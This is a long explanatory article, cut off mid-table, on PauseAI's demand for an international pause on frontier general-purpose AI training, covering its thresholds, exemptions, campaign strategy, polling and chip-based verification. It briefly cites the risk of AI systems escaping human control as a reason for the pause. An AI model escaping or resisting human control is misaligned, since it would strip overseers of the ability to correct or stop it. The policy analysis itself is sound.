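# PauseAI's case for limiting its demands to frontier general-purpose AI training

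## What does PauseAI want to stop, and what would it leave alone?

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to use an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. It grew out of a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The companies kept training, and that May the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht to campaign for a pause with no fixed end date.

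Two organisations now share the name PauseAI. PauseAI Global coordinates a federation of national chapters and manages the movement's main website, which lists Maxime Fournes as chief executive. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and runs, registered in California in January 2024. It is a separate legal entity, as Elmore stressed in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*.

The demand depends on a few technical terms. Training is the computation in which a model learns from data, before anyone uses it. Inference is the computation the finished model uses to produce answers. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a government requires a report or a licence, or forbids the run. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many unrelated kinds of task,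 while narrow AI does one kind, such as reading medical scans. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones now available.

### The text of the proposal

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff wrote that they were not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market, and that only "a very small pool of actors" could train models large enough for the pause to cover. They suggested judging whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total computation used to train it, which they said most researchers regard as a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could then apply to every training run above some threshold.

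PauseAI Global uses the same measure in a much larger scheme. Its proposal of 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024) calls for a treaty signed by every United Nations member state and an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the new agency's consent before starting a training run above a certain size, and again before releasing the finished model. Before release, the agency would red-team the model, with testers trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. PauseAI Global adds that such tests are not enough on their own.

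PauseAI therefore wants countries to allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed", and with oversight during training. A system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The same document lists many ways to check compliance, from tracking chips to rewarding whistleblowers.

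By 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had changed the third test from a comparison with GPT-4 to an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, so the new test is mostly a numerical version of the old one.

A less visible change in the same revision matters more for the exemptions. The February version uses the three tests to define "general AI models", whereas the October version used them to define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two of the tests measure only size, so on a literal reading a very large model that only forecast the weather could cross 10^25 FLOP and count as "general". Such a model is outside the ban only because of one sentence next to the tests, in which PauseAI Global notes that the measure "does not target narrow AI systems, like image recognition used for diagnosing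 cancer". The organisation gives only that example and doesn't define "narrow", so anyone who turned the proposal into a treaty would have to define it.

PauseAI Global also changed its mind about how to reach a treaty. In October 2024 it wanted to use the series of government AI safety summits that Britain had started in 2023. Four months later it complained that the summits had produced nothing legally binding, and asked for a new, faster process that includes both the United States and China and that no single country can veto.

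In the passages that an outside archive quotes from a later version, dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) names the agency the AI Safety Agency and adds a different kind of veto. A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment even of a safe superhuman system, and could object to the instructions or values its makers had given it. The quoted passages give no figures for the ban. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review from spring 2026, the organiser of the British chapter explained that the veto would give a bargaining position to countries that fear exclusion from the benefits of AI, and would let democracies resist a deployment that an authoritarian state meant to use against its own people. On this account, the agency would control any superhuman system before its deployment and could use the system to enforce the treaty. These powers go far beyond a pause on a few companies'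 training runs, although they would apply only after researchers had solved the safety problem.

### Why training, and for how long

Meindertsma explained the choice of target in *Should we pause AI development* (2024), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. He welcomed President Biden's order that AI companies test models before release, but thought such tests come too late. A company can still build a dangerous model and keep it on its own servers, where hackers may get hold of it (he mentioned the leak of Meta's Llama model) or something may go wrong before release. Evaluators also miss capabilities, and users add new ones later when they connect a model to other software or give it a long-term memory. Stopping the model from being trained would prevent all of these problems.

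Greenberg objected that intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities, so a general notion of "too powerful" makes little sense. Meindertsma agreed that the capacities are separate and that the danger comes from particular ones, such as hacking and manipulation. He still wanted a threshold, because nobody can reliably predict before training which capacities a model will acquire.

A threshold stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, as PauseAI Global acknowledges. Its *FAQ* says that current models are not an existential threat, meaning a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control, and that most of the next models probably won't be either. The case for stopping them all is that some could be. Meindertsma put the chance that the next training run would create a dangerously capable AI above 1 per cent, and thought that high enough to stop. He gave the figure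 as a judgement, pointing to researchers' rapidly falling estimates of the time left before superhuman AI.

How long the pause would last depends on what counts as a guarantee of safety. Meindertsma told Greenberg that he wanted a pause until developers can build AI that is "provably safe", with a mathematical guarantee that it will not escape human control or help somebody make a biological weapon. He was not convinced that anyone can build such a system, and he did not know exactly how to define it. Greenberg replied that this would leave companies with no criterion for when they could start again. Meindertsma accepted that the proposal was vague here, but argued that governments can lift a pause whenever they choose, whereas nobody can undo the creation of a superhuman intelligence.

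The word "temporary" in the February 2025 proposal does not rule out a permanent ban. In the same text, PauseAI Global says that alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend, may have no solution, and that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". In its charter of 26 March 2026, however, PauseAI Global (2026) denies asking for AI development to stop permanently and describes a pause that lasts until binding international safety standards are in place. These conditions for ending the pause differ, because governments could agree on binding standards within a few years without anyone having proved anything about the safety of a superhuman system.

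PauseAI US sets its own condition for lifting a pause. In *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, Elmore describes a treaty that pauses frontier development until representative oversight exists and development can continue safely. She said on the institute's podcast that humanity would be wise to spend perhaps a century making sure development is safe, and that it might find superintelligence can never be made safe.

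### What stays legal

PauseAI Global says in its *FAQ* that it does not want to ban all AI. An older version proposes a ban on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and a newer version proposes one on "more powerful general AI systems". In both, PauseAI says "Almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal", and so would most future models.

The newer wording, "more powerful" with no comparison attached, can move with the frontier. The older wording is tied to GPT-4, which many models on the market have long since surpassed. Under either wording, the promise about existing AI holds mainly because the ban applies to training. Neither proposal would require withdrawing a model that people already use, so a system well above the GPT-4 line could stay in service, but its successor could not be trained.

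Meindertsma described what PauseAI would leave alone in terms similar to Greenberg's. He said that under the 2023 open letter, all models then in use would be "completely legal, nothing would change". He then said that PauseAI wanted the pause to last as long as safety required, again "only for the largest models and not the smaller ones". He did not repeat the assurance about existing models word for word when describing PauseAI's own position, but the FAQ comes close to it.

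The Future of Life Institute's letter allowed laboratories to keep developing and refining their existing systems, as Fortune noted. PauseAI Global does not say whether its proposal would let a company keep training an existing model to improve it, or would count that as a new run. The answer would matter a great deal to a company that owns a model already above the threshold.

Elmore has been less willing to promise exemptions. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, the host describes the pause as affecting only models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and leaving out safety research and general work on hardware and software. Elmore replies that "what you said is the example that we generally give". But she adds that PauseAI is in principle open to restrictions on hardware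 or algorithms if they work, and says "I wouldn't say we're committed to exempting other areas". The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but the exchange shows who is talking.

Elmore also said that she was not targeting narrow AI that presents no existential risk or unmitigated social upheaval. She too would therefore leave the cancer scanner alone, though on different grounds. PauseAI Global exempts narrow AI as a category, while Elmore exempts it only as long as it is harmless. A narrow system that could design pathogens would lose her exemption but, on paper, keep PauseAI Global's. Her exemption is conditional because she defines the pause by its result. When she speaks for PauseAI, she said, "it's about the outcome. It's not about the policy". She also refused to give companies criteria for resuming work, on the principle that those who build a dangerous technology owe the public evidence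 of its safety.

The leaders of PauseAI Global hold a similar view. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Da Rui and Fournes wrote that the movement publicly demands a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development". They called this demand an instrument that they would exchange for a better one if it appeared. Both organisations therefore present the limits of the demand as reflecting what they now think is necessary.

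### Where the proposal goes beyond frontier training

The approval rule would cover much smaller models than the ban. In both the October 2024 and the February 2025 texts, PauseAI Global wants to require the agency's approval for training runs of models above "a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)". That number is an example, but it is the only one given.

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run as about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. The factor of 6 is there because, for each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^9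 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The same calculation gives the following figures for larger models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Position relative to the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | about 80,000 times below |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | about 17 times below |
| 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | at the line |
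| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 12 times above |

Developers often train small models on far more data than the rule of thumb suggests, but even a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP, well under a thousandth of the ban's FLOP limit. Models between the first and third rows of the table would be legal to train if they also stayed under the MMLU limit, but they would need a permit from an international agency. The ban's two size tests are far from equivalent. At the rule-of-thumb ratio of data to parameters, a model crosses the FLOP limit at fewer than 300 billion parameters, while the parameter test sets its limit at a trillion.

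PauseAI Global does not clearly exempt narrow AI from the permit requirement. It attaches its note about cancer diagnosis to the ban, and its approval rule covers "AI models" without the qualifier "general". Read literally, the rule would require a hospital supplier with a 2-billion-parameter scan reader to apply. The agency's power over deployments applies to models of any size. PauseAI Global may well intend neither result, and a permit is a lighter burden than a ban, but a small developer who had read only the FAQ would not expect to need a permit.

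PauseAI Global proposes two further measures that it says would "effectively slow down" AI. It would ban training on copyrighted material, which it expects to help with copyright disputes, slow the growth of inequality and delay superintelligence. It would also hold the makers of AI models liable for crimes that other people commit with those models. Neither measure has a threshold, so a copyright ban would bind the maker of a small image generator as firmly as OpenAI, and would determine whether many commercial products of that kind could exist in their present form.

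On an index page from about 2024, PauseAI Global summarised its proposal as a pause on training beyond GPT-4, a ban on training on copyrighted material, and liability for model creators. By early 2026, it had reduced the summary to a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". The full text from February 2025 opens with almost the same words but still includes the copyright ban and liability.

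In the podcast interview, Elmore considered a copyright law requiring developers to pay every contributor to their training data, which might make large language models uneconomic to train. She was open to any policy that led to a pause and had enough support, but she would not promote this one because it obscures her reason for wanting a pause, which is that the models are dangerous regardless of who owns the data. She preferred limits on chips, which she compared to nuclear material.

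The proposal's most far-reaching ideas come last, under long-term policy. PauseAI Global expects better hardware and algorithms to keep cutting the cost of training, until somebody can train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. A rule that applies only to enormous training runs would miss that model. The organisation therefore suggests limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms, and gives the Transformer, the design behind virtually all recent progress in AI, as an example of such a leap. It also suggests limits on some "runtime" innovations, which change what people can do with existing models, and on advances in lithography, chip design, and photonic and quantum computing. In 2024 and 2025 it pointed to the way states suppress illegal pornography as an example of how to enforce such limits. In the April 2026 version it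 pointed to biosecurity, where it says restrictions on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well.

The February 2025 text lists these as things "we should consider", but PauseAI Global has been firmer about hardware elsewhere. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes Nora Belrose, a critic of a pause, who warned of a "hardware overhang" if chips keep improving while training is paused. Belrose warned that AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years, and that a government that lifted the pause all at once would release the whole gain in one jump. PauseAI Global called the concern serious, though it said there are strong arguments against such an overhang, and stated that it "supports a pause on relevant compute improvements as well". Such a pause would cover chip designers and equipment makers, including firms that have never trained a model.

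No government would sign PauseAI Global's proposal as it stands, and the movement does not expect one to. The organiser of the British chapter wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that detailed policy writing is not its strength, and that it generally defers to groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, for draft treaties and exact enforcement methods. PauseAI US (2024) relied on PauseAI Global's proposal in a September 2024 document, referring readers to it for the concrete steps that humanity might take.

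## Is a limited demand easier to win than opposition to all generative AI?

PauseAI chose to limit its demands to frontier general-purpose AI training, partly for political reasons. A campaign against all generative AI, including the products people already use, would appeal to many people, because they blame these systems for lost work, plagiarism or high electricity use. Holly Elmore set out the political reasons for the narrower demand in September 2023, before she registered PauseAI US.

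### Elmore's argument for a short message

Elmore reasoned that a protest movement can tell politicians what the public wants and why, but has little control over the wording of laws, because legislatures rework whatever reaches them. She concluded that a slogan should be short and do little harm if people misunderstand it. She rejected "Align AI" because alignment is a subtle idea and a small misunderstanding could produce a bad policy. She also rejected "Regulate AI" because there are many conflicting ways to regulate any part of AI. She thought "Pause AI" was hard to misread in a harmful way.

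Elmore also wanted to shift the burden of proof. Companies can now go ahead unless somebody shows that a product is too dangerous, whereas under a pause developers would have to show that the next model is safe before building it. She expected the demand to help even if no government adopted a pause, because licensing or compulsory testing would look moderate beside it. She also thought it would make it harder for opponents to dismiss safety campaigners as Luddites who oppose technology itself.

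Elmore made her last argument, about allies, in a later question-and-answer exchange. A reader who doubted that AI could cause extinction asked what PauseAI US offered someone worried about misinformation, plagiarism, job losses and the climate. Elmore replied that the organisation is a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training for any reason, including artists angry about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists, and people who, like her, mainly fear extinction. She argued that they have no reason to quarrel because halting more powerful models helps with all these worries.

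A frontier pause would leave existing models in service, so an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator already on sale would not get them back. Elmore allowed for this in 2023, when she wrote that a pause would address all the harms of AI or at least keep existing ones from getting worse. Exempting existing models reassures ordinary users of AI, but many of her allies most want action against those models.

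The name "Pause AI" is also a difficulty because it doesn't include "frontier" or "training", so a stranger who sees it on a placard could reasonably take it to mean all AI. By Elmore's standard that mistake is safe because it errs towards caution, but for PauseAI Global it is damaging.

### PauseAI Global's version

In about June 2026, Da Rui and Fournes argued that politicians who are already persuaded lack a reason to act, and that voters can give them one by visibly asking for the same thing. Their example was the MEP Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with the organisers of a PauseAI Global conference in the European Parliament that February but asked for more public support. They concluded that a movement therefore "needs one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. They leave the list to policy organisations such as ControlAI, which briefs politicians.

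PauseAI Global also argues that a precise demand protects a movement from capture. A commenter on the essay relayed a worry that inexperienced campaigners who build political will soon lose control of it to more skilled operators. The commenter's example was the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from the railroads. By this account, the railroads ended up using it to suppress competition. Similarly, the leading AI companies would set up a consortium, win an exemption for their own "safety research" and shut out everyone else. PauseAI Global's side replied that a movement built around an exact demand is much harder to divert, because supporters can see when somebody has tampered with the demand. They contrasted this with Occupy Wall Street, which had no clear demand.

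This is a fair answer to the risk of drift among supporters, but a weaker one to the risk that the consortium captures the drafting process. The consortium gets what it wants through an exemption clause, which a two-word slogan doesn't address. PauseAI Global acknowledged this weakness in its reply, since it relied on strong drafting by the policy organisations to make up for it.

The two organisations differ most over general hostility to AI. Elmore sees the mixture of motives as the demand's great strength. Da Rui and Fournes list "Luddite-coding" as one of the ways their movement could fail, and watch for supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms. Their remedy includes "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They will not ally with groups that they expect to foster violence, and the central organisation can revoke national chapters' licence to use the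 PauseAI name. The licence doesn't bind PauseAI US, and another commenter doubted that the public would ever tell apart two organisations with almost the same name.

PauseAI Global still recruits people who have other complaints about AI. A campaign it was running in mid-2026, "AI is not just coming for your job", used worries about employment to draw people's attention to extinction. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organisations and held three simultaneous demonstrations. Both organisations welcome people who are worried about their jobs, but PauseAI Global hopes to shift their concern to extinction, while Elmore sees no need to.

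A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated, in a comment on the essay, that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The director called the danger of PauseAI becoming simply an anti-AI vehicle "a real one". In response, the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and returns to it whenever somebody raises another subject. The estimate is one volunteer's impression of a small chapter, but it fits Elmore's prediction that the demand attracts people with different motives, and it shows why PauseAI Global worries about drift.

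### What voters choose when they have a choice

Elmore could cite encouraging polls in 2023. Just after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51 per cent support. That August, 58 per cent supported a six-month pause, though Elmore wanted an indefinite one.

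Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a more recent survey, which came closer to PauseAI's demand. In July and August 2025, 1,509 American adults were asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Of these, 67 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent were against and the rest were unsure. But respondents were first told that some experts had proposed the idea, and they had no other proposal to choose.

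For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters that June and made them choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. The report calls this an "outright ban", but it is very close to what PauseAI asks for. A separate pair of questions covered a ban on local data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

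| Ban on offer | Alternative on offer | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points once people could choose mandatory standards, while support for the data-centre ban fell by only 19 points. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 per cent more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition, and the second row supports that interpretation.

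PauseAI could object that the choice made standards too appealing. The standards were supposed to stop AI from helping anyone make biological weapons and from escaping human control, and anyone who believes that a regulation can do this has little reason to want a pause as well. PauseAI Global doubts that testing models is enough to do this. Still, the result shows that most voters already oppose unregulated AI development, so the movement would need to convince them that standards won't be enough.

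Support also depends on how the demand is phrased. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 per cent disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, so the 82 per cent probably overstates support. It is still far above the 21 per cent for the ban, even though the condition would have much the same effect as the ban if no company could meet it.

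Polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that public opinion has moved towards PauseAI's position but does not fully match it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. AP-NORC's own account of the survey, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), reported that eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. PauseAI's demand could be seen as either. It is a stop for a frontier laboratory, but voters might well call it a slowdown if they kept all the AI products now on sale and saw no more powerful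 ones arrive.

These figures show that a frontier pause can win a majority against doing nothing but loses badly to a milder option. None of them directly compares a frontier pause with a ban on all generative AI.

### From London to Paris

A march is a harder test of support for a demand than a poll, because people have to give up their time. About 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, in what da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest up to that time. PauseAI organised the march with groups that work on AI's present-day harms. Da Rui and Fournes say that at the citizens' assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord".

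A commenter who was there disputes this. People sat at tables of about eight and shared their concerns, then one person from each table read out a summary, and someone combined the summaries into one list. Extinction was on the list because several people had arrived already believing in the danger. The organising groups had agreed beforehand that the pause would be the march's official demand, and the commenter did not think that anyone had changed their mind.

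The account is specific about what happened in the room, and the commenter, who was considering a donation to PauseAI, had little reason to disparage the event. If the account is right, the march supports Elmore's claim that groups with different concerns can agree on a pause, but not the further claim that working together persuades people of PauseAI's reasons. The same commenter complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction, which suggests that PauseAI can keep its demand in a coalition and still lose sight of the reason for it.

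The best testimony for making a precise demand comes from a march organised by another group, Stop The AI Race. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan described joining a crowd in the low hundreds in San Francisco that July. He would have stayed at home if the theme had been the "diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He came because the demand was simple and the companies could meet it. The group wanted every chief executive of an AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other laboratory did the same.

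That is only one marcher's explanation, and the demand he admired would require less of its targets than PauseAI's. A chief executive could immediately promise to pause if the others did, and keep training models until all of them had joined. The organisers noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause. PauseAI Global wants a treaty among governments, which no company can grant.

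By autumn, the demands were getting broader and vaguer. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* reported that in October protesters across the United States called for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation by Congress. On 14 November, Pause IA, the French chapter of PauseAI, joined Stop The AI Race in a march through Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Marches were planned in San Francisco, New York and Washington the same day. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) described the demand as an international treaty to stop the race to develop AI.

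The march was scheduled for four days before President Trump's visit to China for a summit with Xi Jinping. The organisers' call, published in *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* on the activist calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, asks the two men for an agreement to end the AI arms race. This is a single demand, as da Rui and Fournes recommend, but the call omits the limits in PauseAI Global's proposal and mentions neither training runs nor any exemption for narrow AI. The calendar listed the call under environmental protection and under surveillance and repression, with the tag "StopIA", so a reader who found it there could easily have taken it for a march against AI in general.

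### Demands that have done better

In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the local ballot measures about them. The results were in line with a poll from that May and June, in which YouGov (2026) found that 60 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and 24 per cent favoured one. About half of Republicans were opposed.

PauseAI has won nothing comparable, partly because a town can refuse a building by itself, while a frontier pause needs at least the United States and China. People also know what a data centre would do to their street. But these votes are poor evidence for a campaign against all generative AI, because in the AI Policy Institute's survey, more people accepted a local data centre with guardrails than wanted to ban it. The votes do show that a demand can succeed because it is local, without any reference to extinction.

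PauseAI Global has chosen not to campaign against data centres. Da Rui and Fournes write that parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they don't want the same reputation. When somebody brings up data centres, the Australian director keeps to the facts, then returns to the subject of extinction. PauseAI has a sound reason for this choice, since a company that loses a site in one county can train the same model in another. But the choice also separates PauseAI from voters who have shown that they can beat the AI industry at the ballot box.

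A commenter at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, who was broadly in favour of PauseAI, made a different comparison. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and the commenter wondered whether people who want a slowdown are reluctant to be seen with PauseAI. PauseAI Global's side attributed the difference to the institute's greater reach. The institute spent $17 million in 2024, while PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, so the institute's annual budget was more than eighty times as large. PauseAI Global's side also said that some eminent researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, deliberately keep their distance to protect a middle position.

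Money probably explains much of the gap. In any case, the statement called for a prohibition only on superintelligence, so its success, if anything, supports limited demands, though it may count against using the word "pause". The CeSIA commenter thought the idea could be presented to policymakers in much more palatable ways, and the reply left that task to the policy groups.

An even milder request won support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask any company to slow down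 yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". PauseAI's supporters can still use the result, because a treaty could not work without these tools, and PauseAI Global lists the capacity to pause among the policies its movement would help bring about. But PauseAI has yet to persuade these employees to support a pause itself.

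The CeSIA commenter also questioned whether a popular demand was needed. In the summer of 2026 the American government had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though no visible public movement had asked for it. PauseAI Global's side conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure. But it doubted that they would accept a lasting international limit on a powerful industry that way, because another executive can quickly reverse a sudden decision that lacks public support. The government allowed the models back after several weeks.

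## Could countries check that nobody is training a frontier model?

A government that stopped frontier training would lose ground to any rival that carried on in secret. A treaty therefore needs a way for each party to check that the others are complying. PauseAI Global and PauseAI US both think frontier training is unusually easy to check. It requires thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. A building full of these chips draws a conspicuous amount of power, and few developers can pay for the chips and the power. Inspectors can therefore count chips and visit sites, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material.

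Elmore made this argument in September 2023. She pointed to Nvidia's near monopoly on AI chips and the huge amount of computation frontier training takes, and thought there were few enough developers for monitoring to be realistic. She accepted that these chokepoints might not last, but saw this as a reason to start soon, because an early pause would slow the changes that make monitoring harder.

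### Where the chips come from

*Building the Pause Button*, written by volunteers for PauseAI's main website, traces the AI chip supply chain firm by firm. The most advanced AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project a chip's pattern onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, with optics from the German firm Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of modern AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this chain.

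ASML's machines have remote kill switches, so the volunteers write that in some ways "the Pause button is already built". But the switches would only stop the production of new chips, and millions are already in use.

The argument is weakest on China. The volunteers report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips on older machines, is about three years behind the best, and produces many defective chips in each batch. Any treaty would therefore need to put inspectors in Chinese factories as well as monitor ASML and TSMC.

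### How many chips, and for how long

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. A real training run might get about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each chip. The length of a run in days is its total FLOP divided by (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400), where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table also gives rough figures for power, assuming about one kilowatt per chip, and for the price of the chips, assuming about $30,000 each in mid-2025.

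| Training FLOP | H100 chips | Days | Power | Price of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 29 | 10 megawatts | $300 million |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 29 | 1 megawatt | $30 million |
| 10^22 | 8 | 36 | 8 kilowatts | $240,000 |
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 kilowatt | $30,000 |

The first row describes an industrial project at the level of PauseAI Global's ban, and the third describes a single server. A ban on all generative AI would have to cover every row, as well as finished models that people have already copied to their own computers, which need no further training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can feasibly stop people from using openly released models. They doubted that governments could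 monitor consumer computers, and thought it would be wrong to try.

The arithmetic suggests that countries could check compliance with PauseAI Global's ban but not with its permit rule. The organisation would require an international agency's approval for the model in the last row, which has 1 billion parameters, yet one chip can train it in half a week. A government could demand permits from companies that obey the law, but other countries would have no practical way to check that everyone had applied.

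Training time matters as much as the number of chips. A site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days, so inspectors who could find only sites with at least 10,000 chips might miss a violator who used fewer chips for longer.

### Finding the sites

PauseAI Global takes its list of ten verification methods from a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues. Three of them help to find data centres:

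- Satellites and infrared cameras can spot large buildings and their heat, unless the owner has camouflaged them or put them underground.
- Electricity records can reveal heavy use, but factories and other large consumers have similar records.
- Whistleblowers can report a secret project if they have access to it and enough legal and financial protection.

Four more methods trace the chips. Officials can inspect chip factories, study customs data, search financial records for large purchases, and track the location of each chip. Customs data miss chips that a country makes for itself, and owners can falsify a chip's location. The last three methods are ways to check what the chips are doing: inspections of data centres, inspections of AI developers, and reporting systems built into the chips. PauseAI Global acknowledges that each method has weaknesses and that officials often have to combine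 several.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with extinction risks, tested the limits of such methods. They divided the problem in a similar way. A treaty's enforcers must find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and stop anyone from misusing supervised chips. For each task, they looked for the facility size below which enforcement stops working.

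They expect new chips to remain traceable through the supply chain for years to come. Supervised chips are also manageable, since an operator can cut power to the whole site in the worst case. The search for hidden sites would fail before either of these.

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that sites with about 10,000 or more H100 chips are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

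The figure is less certain than it looks because it rests on a single analysis of satellite images, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public information. However, the figure applies only to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. The researchers could not rule out that an owner could deliberately hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

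Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of the size in the table's first row. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked yet, but a treaty's inspectors would have to ask them.

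The risk from hidden training sites depends on the compute threshold a treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the four that specify a ban set the threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a forbidden run if the threshold were 10^27, but a month if it were 10^25. A higher threshold is far easier to police, though it permits more powerful models.

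### Seeing what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show whether they are training a new model or running an old one. This is a serious gap for PauseAI Global, which wants to stop only the training.

The organisation's founder helped to write a paper on ways to close it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, with Meindertsma among them, designed what they call a Compute Pause Button. It combines controls on hardware, records of where chips go, and legal limits on production and export. The controls on hardware differ greatly in how soon they could work:

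| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows after a set amount of computation until its owner gets a new licence | Within a year, through a software update | Skilled owners may tamper with it or forge licences |
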